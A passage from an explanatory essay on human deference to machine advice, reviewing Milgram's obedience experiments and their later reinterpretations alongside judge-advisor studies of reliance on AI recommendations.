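# Why people defer to machine advice, and what the revised reading of Milgram's obedience experiments implies

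## Obedience experiments and advice experiments

Deference means acting on or adopting another's judgement in place of one's own, whether from duty, loyalty, trust or convenience. People defer to doctors and bosses, and now to machines too, as when a radiologist accepts a program's reading of a scan or a bank clerk goes along with a credit score. People sometimes follow a machine when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right.

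Two kinds of experiment bear on why people defer to machine advice. In obedience experiments, which the psychologist Stanley Milgram made famous at Yale in the early 1960s, someone in charge tells a participant to do something he would rather not do. In advice experiments, a participant answers a question, sees another answer from a person or a machine, and may change his mind. The obedience experiments are better known, and psychologists have since revised their explanation of Milgram's result. Whether either explanation helps explain deference to machines depends a good deal on exactly what happened in his laboratory.

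### Milgram's baseline experiment

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding area, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. The men thought they had signed up for a study of memory and learning. Each received $4.50 for turning up, which he could keep whatever happened afterwards.

At the laboratory the participant met two people. The experimenter, a high school biology teacher playing a part, wore a gray technician's coat and kept a stern, impassive manner. The other man seemed to be a second volunteer but was a 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained for the role. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and that the study would pair up adults as teachers and learners to find out. The participant and the accountant then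 drew slips of paper for the roles. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always became the teacher and the accountant the learner.

The participant watched the learner being strapped into an "electric chair" in the next room, with an electrode on his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. The participant then sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels above the switches ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine was fake, but the participant got one real 45-volt shock from it, which helped convince him that it worked.

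The participant had to read out pairs of words and then test the learner on them. He had to give a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one. He made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded once more after 315 volts and was silent from then on. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

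Participants often turned to the experimenter at this point, and Milgram had scripted four replies for him, now known as prods, to use when a participant hesitated. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". The second prod was "The experiment requires that you continue", and the third told the participant that carrying on was absolutely essential. The fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on". He could use each prod only if the one before it had failed, and he started again from the first each time the participant balked. If the man still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended and nothing else happened to him.

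Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Five refused to go past 300, four gave one more shock and quit, and the other five stopped between 330 and 375. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict how 100 people would behave, and the most pessimistic guessed that three would reach 450 volts.

Most of the men who continued were visibly tense. Milgram describes them sweating, trembling, stuttering and digging their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 participants had fits of nervous laughter. Participants afterwards rated how painful the last shocks had been for the learner, giving an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale.

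The word "baseline" causes some confusion in this literature. Milgram went on to run more than 20 conditions, with very different rates of obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which pools most of them, calls the 1963 version "no feedback" and uses "baseline" for the next condition, in which the learner cries out from the adjoining room and 25 of 40 participants went to the end. The difference of one participant hardly matters, but the scripts also differ, and retellings tend to blend them. *Obedience to Authority* (Uzelac and Yang) describes the learner banging on the wall and demanding release at 150 volts, which did not happen in the 1963 experiment, where 26 participants went to the end.

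### The advice experiment

Advice experiments are much less dramatic than obedience experiments. They usually use a design called the judge-advisor system. The participant, or "judge", makes an estimate alone, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The adviser can be a person, a program, or just a labeled number on a screen.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) contains a recent example. Sixty-nine participants played city managers as a university course assignment. In each round they read a card about a municipal problem, such as how many applications a grant program would attract, and made a forecast. They then saw a recommendation labeled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and forecast again. Better forecasts earned a higher score in the game.

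The standard measure of what the advice did is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first forecasts 400 applications, the adviser's figure is 500, and the participant's final forecast is 440. The participant has moved 40 of a possible 100, so the weight of advice is 40/100, or 0.4. Someone who sticks with 400 scores 0, someone who switches to 500 scores 1, and someone who splits the difference scores 0.5. (How much weight a piece of advice deserves is a separate matter, and depends on how accurate each side is.)

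The formula handles some cases poorly. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. If the two are very close, a tiny revision can produce an enormous score. A participant who reacts against the advice and drops from 400 to 380 gets −0.2, but researchers commonly round this up to 0, so moving away from the advice is scored the same as ignoring it. In the city manager experiment, the researchers excluded cases where the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart and forced the remaining scores into the range from 0 to 1.

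After those adjustments, the average weights were 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The order changed when the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds for each source, a method that gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. The city's AI then had the highest weight at 0.65, with the other two at 0.55. The margins of error overlap heavily, and each source appeared with different tasks in a fixed order, so I would not read a preference for any source into these numbers. Similar care is due wherever a large claim about humans and machines is based on a small gap in weight of advice.

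Many decisions are choices between options, such as whether a price is fair or too high, or whether a scan is clear, so researchers can't measure how far someone's answer moves toward the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that they instead use the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer and adopt the AI's.

Both measures require the participant's first answer. Without it, researchers can't distinguish a participant who already agreed with the machine from one who changed their answer to match it, and only the second has deferred. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and found that 20 collected a first decision before showing the advice.

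### Over-reliance, under-reliance and discrimination

A high weight of advice is good if the advice is good. To judge whether people follow a machine when they should, researchers also need to know when the machine was right. There are then four possible outcomes, since a person can follow or reject advice that is right or wrong.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
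| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong and act on the difference. A person who discriminates well mostly accepts correct advice (the top left cell) and rejects wrong advice (the bottom right cell). A person who merely becomes more trusting moves from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

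An experiment on used cars illustrates the distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices in car listings were reasonable, using advice from an AI model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. The researchers hoped the extra detail would help people catch the model's mistakes.

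| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference between the two | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Correct decisions rose by about five points because people agreed more often with a model that was usually right. They also followed its wrong advice more often, and the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice, a simple measure of how well they told the two apart, barely changed. If they had agreed with the model every time, without looking at the cars, they would have scored 75%.

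Participants saw the advice alongside the listing and gave no answer beforehand, so those counted as having "followed" it include people who would have reached the same verdict alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many people deferred, but good evidence that accuracy can rise with almost no gain in discrimination. The difference between accuracy and discrimination would matter a great deal if the model got worse.

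### Orders, rules, advice and defaults

A machine's output can reach a person in several forms, and the form affects what following it means. If a bank manager tells a clerk to refuse a particular applicant, that is an order. If bank policy requires her to refuse everyone with a score under 600, that is a rule, which applies even when nobody else is present. If a program marks the applicant as unlikely to repay and leaves the decision to her, that is advice. If the program will send a refusal at five o'clock unless she steps in, the refusal is a default.

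Philosophers distinguish orders from advice by the kind of reason each gives. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor giving a diagnosis is a theoretical authority, whose judgement is a reason to believe something. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. According to an older version of the article, experts do not normally impose duties, and laypeople are free to take their advice or leave it.

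Research on AI advice mostly keeps to the same boundary. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues review only systems that offer input and leave the decision to a human, excluding those that act on their own until someone overrides them. The boundary is less clear in workplaces. If the clerk must justify in writing every departure from the program's advice, and her manager counts the departures, the advice becomes almost a rule.

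Believing someone is also different from doing what they say. Many of Milgram's participants told the experimenter that the shocks were wrong but then pressed the next switch.

People can also trust an adviser more without behaving detectably differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations on each scale. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

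The experiment shows that a high rating for an adviser is poor evidence that anyone has acted on the advice, so questionnaires about trust cannot replace measures of behaviour. It does not prove that trust has no effect on behaviour, because participants had little opportunity to defer. When advisers of either kind suggested an amount, they suggested nearly the same one, about £36, and the chatbot endorsed what the person already had in mind in 87% of conversations.

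### From shocks to diagnoses and loans

Following a machine's advice differs from obeying an order, so Milgram's 65% is not even a rough forecast of how many people will go along with a faulty machine. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* sets out four elements that psychologists usually require before they call something obedience: a legitimate authority, a demand that seems immoral, a feeling of conflict, and a resolution of the conflict in the authority's favour. When a doctor thinks a mole is harmless and sees that a program has classed it as malignant, the program has no authority to command her, and calling the mole malignant does not offend her conscience. She may feel torn, but over a question of fact, and if she changes her mind she may be doing what a good doctor should.

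Milgram's experiment had no counterpart to that last possibility, because continuing was never the right thing to do. It can therefore measure how far people followed instructions, but not how well they told good instructions from bad. Defying every instruction would have been admirable in his laboratory, but a doctor who rejected every recommendation from an accurate program would harm her patients.

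The circumstances differ as well. Milgram attributed the high rate of obedience partly to features of the situation, including Yale's reputation, the apparently worthy purpose, the participant's sense of obligation after volunteering, and a closed setting with nobody to consult. In describing the participant's conflict, he also noted that two people were making incompatible demands and that there was little time to think. A clerk with a loan file can often ask a colleague, and no experimenter stands behind her with scripted instructions to continue. But she knows the applicant only as a name on a form, whereas Milgram's participants heard the learner pounding on the wall, so she lacks one of the strongest reasons they had to stop. It is therefore unclear whether the 65% obedience rate would overstate or understate deference to machine advice.

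Advice experiments are closer to the situations of the doctor and the clerk, but they also have gaps. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and the AI was simulated in seven. Someone paid £2.50 to judge car prices online doesn't risk annoying a supervisor or losing a patient. Real workplaces have both on-screen advice and a chain of command. A finding from either kind of experiment applies to a workplace only if its cause is also present there, so applying it requires identifying the cause first.

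Milgram's baseline experiment does not by itself show why participants continued. They were told to go on, but an apparent expert had also told them that the shocks would do no lasting damage, and a man who believed this had a reason to continue that had little to do with obedience. Researchers have proposed five explanations of deference that might apply to him, or to someone following a machine. The obedience explanation, which was Milgram's own, is that people enter an agentic state, in which they see themselves as the instrument of an authority and no longer feel responsible for what they do. The identification explanation is that people follow those whose group, purpose or values they share. The theory of engaged followership, for example, holds that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific aims. The situational explanation is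 that people give in to pressures such as the discomfort of refusing someone face to face or the difficulty of finding a way out. The accuracy explanation is that people follow whoever they believe is right more often. The effort explanation is that people follow because checking is work and an answer is already in front of them.

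## The obedience account, in which people hand responsibility to an authority

Milgram gave his full explanation in a 1974 book, more than a decade after the first experiment. He argued that the men giving the shocks had stopped regarding them as their own doing. In his view, the men had not turned cruel, and most still thought it was wrong to hurt the learner.

### The agentic state

Milgram thought natural selection had favoured people who could work in a hierarchy, because organised groups can do things that crowds can't. A person acting alone needs conscience to check his impulses, but a hierarchy would break down if every member tested every instruction against his own conscience. He concluded that people must be able to switch between an autonomous mode, in which they act for their own purposes and their conscience applies, and an agentic state, in which they act for someone else's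 purposes and no longer check instructions against their conscience. None of Milgram's experiments tests the evolutionary story, but his claim that people hand responsibility to an authority doesn't depend on it.

Milgram thought that years of obeying parents, teachers and employers prepare people for the agentic state, and that the immediate situation then triggers it. Someone has to appear to be legitimately in charge. That person doesn't need much prestige, since even a theatre usher has authority over where people sit. The subordinate also has to belong to the authority's system, so spectators at a parade don't turn left when a colonel shouts "Left face". Finally, the orders have to fit the authority's function. A captain can send a soldier into danger but can't order him to embrace his girlfriend.

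Someone in this state listens closely to the authority and much less to anyone else, and accepts the authority's description of events. He still has moral feelings, but they concern how well he is doing his job. Milgram's most vivid example is an unemployed man of about fifty, whom he calls Fred Prozi. At 180 volts Prozi refused to take responsibility for the learner. The experimenter said the responsibility was his own, and Prozi went on. At 375 volts Prozi raised the issue again, got the same assurance and continued to 450, protesting politely throughout.

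Milgram used the term "binding factors" for whatever keeps a person in the agentic state. The shocks increase in small steps, so a participant who stops at 300 volts has to admit that 285 was wrong too. Refusing also means breaking a promise to help and telling the experimenter to his face that he is not fit to run his own experiment. Milgram suggested that readers try greeting a revered professor by his first name to feel how hard this is.

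Strain pulls the other way. It comes from the learner's cries, from the participant's own values and even from fear of a lawsuit. But people can relieve strain without refusing. Some of Milgram's participants looked away, some pressed the switch as briefly as they could, and some blamed the learner for being stubborn. Complaining could have the same effect, because a man who had objected aloud could think of himself as opposed to the shocks while he went on giving them. Milgram put the theory as an inequality. A person obeys when

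B > s − r

where B is the strength of the binding factors, s is the strain, and r is the amount of strain that these tactics relieve. When the remaining strain exceeds B, he disobeys. Milgram had no way of measuring any of these quantities, so the formula is a summary of the theory and can't be used to calculate how many people will obey.

The theory combines a loss of felt responsibility with a set of binding factors, and either part could be true without the other. Many of the binding factors would make it awkward to stop even for someone who felt fully responsible. The situational explanation includes the binding factors but doesn't require the loss of felt responsibility.

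### Milgram's variations

Most of Milgram's evidence consists of his own counts of how many people still went to 450 volts when he changed one feature of the experiment.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant must force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
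| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Ordinary person suggests the shock levels | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| A fellow teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Participant chooses the shock levels | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Milgram used the last row as evidence that the participants did not enjoy hurting people. When they could choose the shock level themselves, they gave an average shock between the third and fourth of the 30 switches. In the first four rows, obedience fell as the learner came closer, which shows the effect of strain.

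The best evidence that rank matters comes from conditions that changed who gave the orders. In one, the experimenter left the room without saying which shocks to use, and an actor posing as another volunteer proposed raising the shock one step after each mistake. Sixteen of the 20 participants refused. When the actor took over the switches, almost all of these 16 protested and five physically intervened. One lifted him out of his chair and threw him into a corner, whereas participants who defied the experimenter stayed polite.

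In two further conditions, an experimenter took the learner's place in the electric chair. When an ordinary person insisted that the shocks continue, all 20 participants stopped as soon as the experimenter asked to be let out. But when a second experimenter gave the orders, 13 of 20 went to 450 volts, about the same rate as with an ordinary learner. The two experimenters had been equals until a coin toss put one in the chair. Milgram concluded that a person's authority comes from his position in the situation and is lost when he leaves it.

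When one experimenter said to stop and the other said to go on, 18 of the 20 participants stopped at that moment, and some tried to work out which experimenter was senior. This result is harder to interpret because anyone who stopped was also obeying an experimenter. It shows that a split among authorities can end the harm, but it doesn't show that people were acting on their own judgement.

In the condition with rebellious peers, two actors playing fellow teachers walked away from the generator, one after 150 volts and the other after 210. Milgram thought they helped participants disobey in several ways: they showed that refusal was possible and had no terrible consequences, they stayed in the room as disapproving witnesses, and they left the participant alone with a responsibility that the three had shared. Only the last depends on his theory of responsibility. The peers' effect on obedience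 may also be fragile. Uzelac and Yang describe a partial replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger (2009) in which people who had watched one confederate refuse obeyed as often as people who had not.

The highest rate in the table, 92.5%, came when the participant did a supporting task and someone else gave the shocks. This fits a broader pattern described in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), in which splitting an action along a chain of command spreads responsibility and can make harmful behaviour easier.

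The low obedience rate in the telephone condition supports Milgram's account less clearly than it seems to. Several participants gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered and assured him over the phone that they were following instructions. They had evidently kept their own judgement and wanted to avoid an argument. This behaviour fits the binding factors better than a loss of responsibility.

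For the Bridgeport condition, Milgram moved the experiment to a shabby office of an invented firm. The share of participants who obeyed to the end fell from 65% to 47.5%, but he did not consider the difference reliable. He was probably right, since only half of the 40 participants had obeyed to the end at Yale when he used different actors.

### The 2014 synthesis

With only 20 or 40 people in each condition, any single comparison between conditions is unreliable. Haslam and colleagues therefore combined 21 of the conditions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to the end. They coded each condition for 14 features and used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature is related to the odds of obedience while holding the others constant.

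Eight features of the experiment affected obedience. The strongest was whether anyone told the participant to raise the shocks, followed by pressure from rebellious peers. Obedience was also lower when the experimenter was absent, when experimenters contradicted each other, and when the learner was physically close. It was lower still when the learner was the participant's friend or relative, with only three of 20 participants continuing to the final shock. Having someone else press the switch raised obedience, while the prestige of the setting made no detectable difference.

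(The synthesis counts four of 20 as obedient when the experimenters disagreed, against Milgram's zero. It uses a second part of that condition, because the first part ended at 150 volts.)

The eighth result seems to count against Milgram's account. With the other features held constant, obedience was higher when an ordinary person gave the orders than when a researcher did. Haslam and colleagues warn that this result may be unreliable, but also suggest that earlier writers overestimated the importance of legitimate authority. The result depends on two small conditions. In one, a supposed volunteer suggested the shock levels, and four of 20 participants continued to the end. In the other, the experimenter put the volunteer in charge before leaving, and 11 of 20 did. Milgram could reply that the second volunteer had real authority because the experimenter had delegated it to him. The two conditions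 also differed in how clearly anyone directed the participant, so they can't settle how much legitimate authority matters.

The synthesis found that features on the learner's side, such as closeness, explained about as much of the variation as features on the experimenter's side. This is awkward for Milgram, because a theory of obedience that deals only with authority leaves out a large part of what happened. The identification account goes further and explains many of the same experimental variations as changes in whose side the participant was on. Uzelac and Yang also cite the synthesis as evidence against the agentic state, but they do so on the mistaken basis that it found the perceived legitimacy of the scientific enterprise to have the strongest effect.

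### Replications in Poland

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure. Burger's version stops at 150 volts, because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point went on to the end. In Burger's study, 70% of participants were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent condition, a difference that could be due to chance.

Dariusz Doliński and colleagues ran a version of this procedure in Poland in 2015, and according to Uzelac and Yang, 90% of participants complied fully. People were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but so few withdrew that this difference could be due to chance.

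In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) tested the role of responsibility in a later experiment in the same line of research. They pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" only tested the learner and punished his mistakes, without teaching him anything. They reasoned that participants who had taught the learner themselves would feel partly responsible for his errors and be less inclined to leave everything to the experimenter.

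The study had 80 participants, half in each version. In the examiner version, the learner studied eight pairs of syllables alone. In the teacher version, the participant spent about eight minutes teaching him the pairs. In both versions, the participant then tested the learner under the experimenter's instructions, using ten switches that went up to 150 volts.

| | Examiners | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
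| Pressed all ten switches | 36 of 40 (90%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| Median number of prods needed | 0 | 0.5 |

The difference in refusals was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and the researchers' Bayesian analysis leaned toward no difference. The difference in prods was significant (p = 0.025). Teaching therefore seems to have made people more hesitant, but the experiment is weak evidence that it made them disobey. It is also unclear whether responsibility was the cause, because Grzyb and Dolinski did not ask participants how responsible they felt, and eight minutes of working together could have made them like the learner more.

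The 90% figure is not directly comparable with Burger's 70%. Grzyb and Dolinski removed the learner's final demand to be let out and counted people who pressed the tenth switch. Burger counted people who were ready to go on after hearing that demand, which is a harder test.

Grzyb and Dolinski report another of their group's experiments, in which obedience was as high when the experimenter introduced the study as commercial market research as when he presented it as science. This result fits Milgram's view that people respond to whoever is in charge better than it fits a theory that they continue for the sake of science.

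### The sense of agency under orders

People who have hurt someone on instructions have a motive to say they did not feel responsible, so some researchers use an indirect measure. The sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects, seems to change how people perceive time. If someone presses a key voluntarily and hears a tone a moment later, the gap seems shorter than after an involuntary movement, an effect psychologists call temporal binding. *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* distinguishes the sense of agency from the feeling of responsibility, which researchers mostly measure by asking people about it.

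In 2016 the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues applied the method to obedience. Pairs of participants took turns harming each other for small sums of money, either freely or on the experimenter's orders, and estimated the time between keypress and tone. The time seemed longer when they acted under orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency.

In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) repeated the part of the experiment in which participants took money from each other, but without turn-taking, since someone who has just lost money may want revenge. Participants met online, the victim was a fake participant, and a recording gave the orders. On average, participants estimated the time between their keypress and its result at 370 milliseconds under orders and 348 when they chose freely. Their ratings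 of autonomy were also lower under orders, at 2.5 compared with 6.0. But orders affected the time estimates about equally whether or not the keypress did any harm, so the effect may reflect the lack of choice more than people giving up moral responsibility.

The result does not always appear. In a London experiment reported in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), participants gave another person mildly painful shocks for five pence a shock. Among the 25 participants tested in a brain scanner, orders had no average effect on temporal binding, but the same people's ratings of their own responsibility fell by nearly two-thirds under orders, from 855 to 316 on the researchers' scale.

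These ratings are good evidence that people feel less responsible under orders, though they may also reflect the common view that whoever gives an order shares the blame. They don't show that feeling less responsible causes people to obey. Participants in the scanner gave an average of about 26 shocks out of a possible 48 when they could choose, slightly more than the 24 they were ordered to give.

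In the experiments that *Only giving orders?* describes, commanders also had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and acted for themselves. This complicates the obedience account, because a commander's sense of agency should be strong if responsibility passes up the hierarchy. Perhaps nobody in a chain of command feels that they caused what happens.

### Distress and concern for the learner

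The main difficulty for Milgram's theory is that men who had become mere instruments should have been calm, yet many of his participants sweated and trembled. Some also tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer as they read out the options. Uzelac and Yang count both reactions as evidence against the agentic state. They also cite a virtual-reality version by Mar Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2018), in which participants showed concern for the learner even while following instructions.

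Milgram answered that the shift to the agentic state was only partial in the laboratory, like a light doze from which a loud enough noise can wake someone. He took distress as a sign that a man's own values were still active, and its intensity as a sign of how strongly something kept him from disobeying. Stressing the right answer also fits this account, since it let a participant try to help the learner without openly defying the experimenter.

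Under this reply, calm participants are fully in the agentic state and distressed ones are partly in it, so no display of emotion can count against the theory. A better test is to ask who participants thought was responsible. Milgram had them divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible, while those who obeyed assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. The difference is in the direction Milgram predicted, but the obedient participants had clearly not given up all responsibility. Grzyb and Dolinski caution that participants answered afterwards, when they had had time to blame themselves.

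The most defensible version of the theory is therefore more modest than Milgram's. Someone can be upset about harming another person and still see the decision as partly someone else's, which may make it easier to continue. Uzelac and Yang report later work by Burger and colleagues that supports this version. In that work, feeling personally responsible was important in people's decisions to resist, while concern for the victim often made them reluctant without making them stop.

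### What the account predicts for machines

Applied to machines, the obedience account predicts that deference depends on how much authority people think the machine has. Suppose a bank makes a program its official judge of loan applications. A clerk would defer to it more than to an equally accurate program that she found herself. She would also defer more if her manager told her that the bank would take responsibility for any mistakes, and less if she had to sign each decision in her own name. If she followed the program out of obedience, she would readily say that the system required it. Milgram noticed that people who obey tend to cite their orders, whereas people who conform to a group tend to deny that the group influenced them.

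If the obedience account is right, people should defer less when a colleague openly overrules the program, or when two official systems disagree. These predictions are less useful for testing the account, because either event also gives people a reason to think the program is wrong. A good test would change the program's rank, or who is responsible for the outcome, without changing its accuracy.

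Machines usually give instructions without a human authority in the room, and Milgram's results suggest that the authority's absence weakens obedience but does not eliminate it. In one condition included in the 2014 synthesis, the experimenter left recorded instructions and went away, and 15 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. But they had met him first and knew the recorded orders were his. Someone at home who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous has no such relationship with it, so the obedience account does little to explain why she might accept a wrong answer.

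## The identification account, in which people follow those whose aims they share

A clerk can follow a loan program without thinking that it outranks her. She may believe that it makes lending fairer and that she helps by going along with it. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have used this kind of identification to explain Milgram's results, in their theory of engaged followership. (Alexander Haslam is not the Nick Haslam who led the 2014 synthesis of Milgram's conditions.)

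### The case for engaged followership

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, describe the participant as torn between two voices. The experimenter wants him to go on for the sake of science. The learner, who seems to be an ordinary volunteer like himself, wants to stop. The participant identifies with both of them to some degree, so he lets someone down whatever he does, and he follows the one he identifies with more. What matters is therefore a difference:

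relative identification = identification with the experimenter − identification with the learner

If the identification account is right, participants should give stronger shocks the more they identify with the experimenter relative to the learner. The account also predicts their distress, which Milgram's theory has trouble explaining, because a participant with ties to both people would feel torn between them.

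The two theories also disagree about what the participant notices. In Milgram's agentic state, people largely ignore everyone but the authority. Haslam and Reicher think that participants did listen to the learner and decided, unhappily, that the science mattered more. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) cites an analysis by the psychologist Dominic Packer, who found that participants were most likely to quit when the learner protested most strongly, notably at 150 volts. People who were ignoring him would not have quit at those moments.

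Haslam and Reicher also draw on the case of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Many people have linked Milgram's results to Eichmann, whom the philosopher Hannah Arendt portrayed as a diligent bureaucrat. But Eichmann believed in what he was doing. Later historians found that his orders were often vague, that he worked out the practical details himself, and that he defied his superior Heinrich Himmler when he thought Himmler too soft. Haslam and Reicher saw something similar in a prison study they ran with the BBC, which randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The men did not simply adopt their roles. The prisoners came to identify with each other and overthrew the guards, and later a committed group conspired to set up a much harsher regime.

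These cases show that believers can do terrible things with energy and imagination, but they are weak evidence about a postal clerk in New Haven who had met the experimenter that day. For evidence about Milgram's participants, Haslam and Reicher point to what those participants said after he had told them the truth about the experiment and praised their contribution to science. One replied, "I am happy to have been of service". But Milgram had just offered him this flattering way to see his behaviour. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski suggest that such explanations may simply protect people's self-esteem, and note that participants gave many other reasons in interviews.

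### Milgram's variations as changes of side

Engaged followership can explain most of the variations that Milgram explained with authority and strain.

| Change to the experiment | Milgram's explanation | Explanation by identification |
|---|---|---|
| Learner sits in the same room | More strain | Stronger tie to the learner |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | Authority is weaker at a distance | Weaker tie to the experimenter |
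| Ordinary person suggests the shocks | He has no authority | He does not represent science |
| Two experimenters disagree | Authority contradicts itself | Science no longer speaks with one voice |
| Fellow teachers refuse | Refusal looks possible and safe | A group forms on the learner's side |
| Office in Bridgeport replaces Yale | No reliable effect | Less prestigious science, so a weaker tie |

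Both accounts predict lower obedience in the first five rows, so those results don't favor either one. The accounts differ only in the last row, where Haslam and Reicher count the drop in obedience at Bridgeport as support for the identification account, although that drop is unreliable.

Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, looked for a more systematic test. Milgram had never measured identification, so they asked people to estimate it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* describes the method. The raters were 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year psychology students who had not yet learned about Milgram. They heard descriptions of his baseline experiment and then of 15 variants, and judged how far each variant would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter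 and the scientific community, and how far with the learner and the general community.

The researchers compared these ratings with the share of Milgram's participants who went to 450 volts in each variant. Obedience was much higher in variants where raters expected participants to identify more with the experimenter, and much lower where they expected them to identify more with the learner. The difference between the two ratings also predicted obedience very strongly.

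The study is ingenious, but its raters were guessing about strangers from a written summary. A student who reads that the learner is in the same room may think "I would stop there" and therefore give the learner a high identification score. In that case, the ratings would really be predictions of obedience. The study also compares 15 conditions rather than individual people, so it can't show that those who identified more with the experimenter were the ones who continued. The 2014 synthesis by Nick Haslam and colleagues accounts for much of the same variation using plain features of the set-up, such as distance.

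Critics have found two further problems. Le and Caspar (2026) report in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* that the researchers told raters, as a starting point, that identification in Milgram's original study had been high with the experimenter, at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and only moderate with the learner. Raters may have inferred from this what the researchers expected. Grzyb and Dolinski point to one of Milgram's best-known conditions, in which the learner complains about his heart. The expert raters thought participants would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet about two-thirds of participants went to 450 volts.

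Defenders could answer that the scale has no natural zero, so only the ranking of the conditions matters. They could then keep the correlation, but they would have to give up the simple claim that people follow whichever voice they identify with more. Reicher and his co-authors called the method unorthodox and presented the study as a reason to run direct experiments.

### The order that nobody followed

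The most quoted evidence for engaged followership comes from the experimenter's four prods. Only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order. If Milgram's participants were following orders, this prod should have worked well.

Jerry Burger and colleagues (2011) examined what happened after each prod in Burger's partial replication. *Nothing by mere authority* (Haslam, Reicher and Birney, 2014) reports that 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and none after the fourth. Burger's team concluded that the more a prod resembled an order, the less likely people were to comply, according to *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011). Some of Milgram's own participants reacted the same way. One told the experimenter, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America".

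Haslam and Reicher explain the pattern by saying that the experimenter treats the participant as a partner in a shared project when he makes a request or gives a reason, but becomes an opponent when he gives an order.

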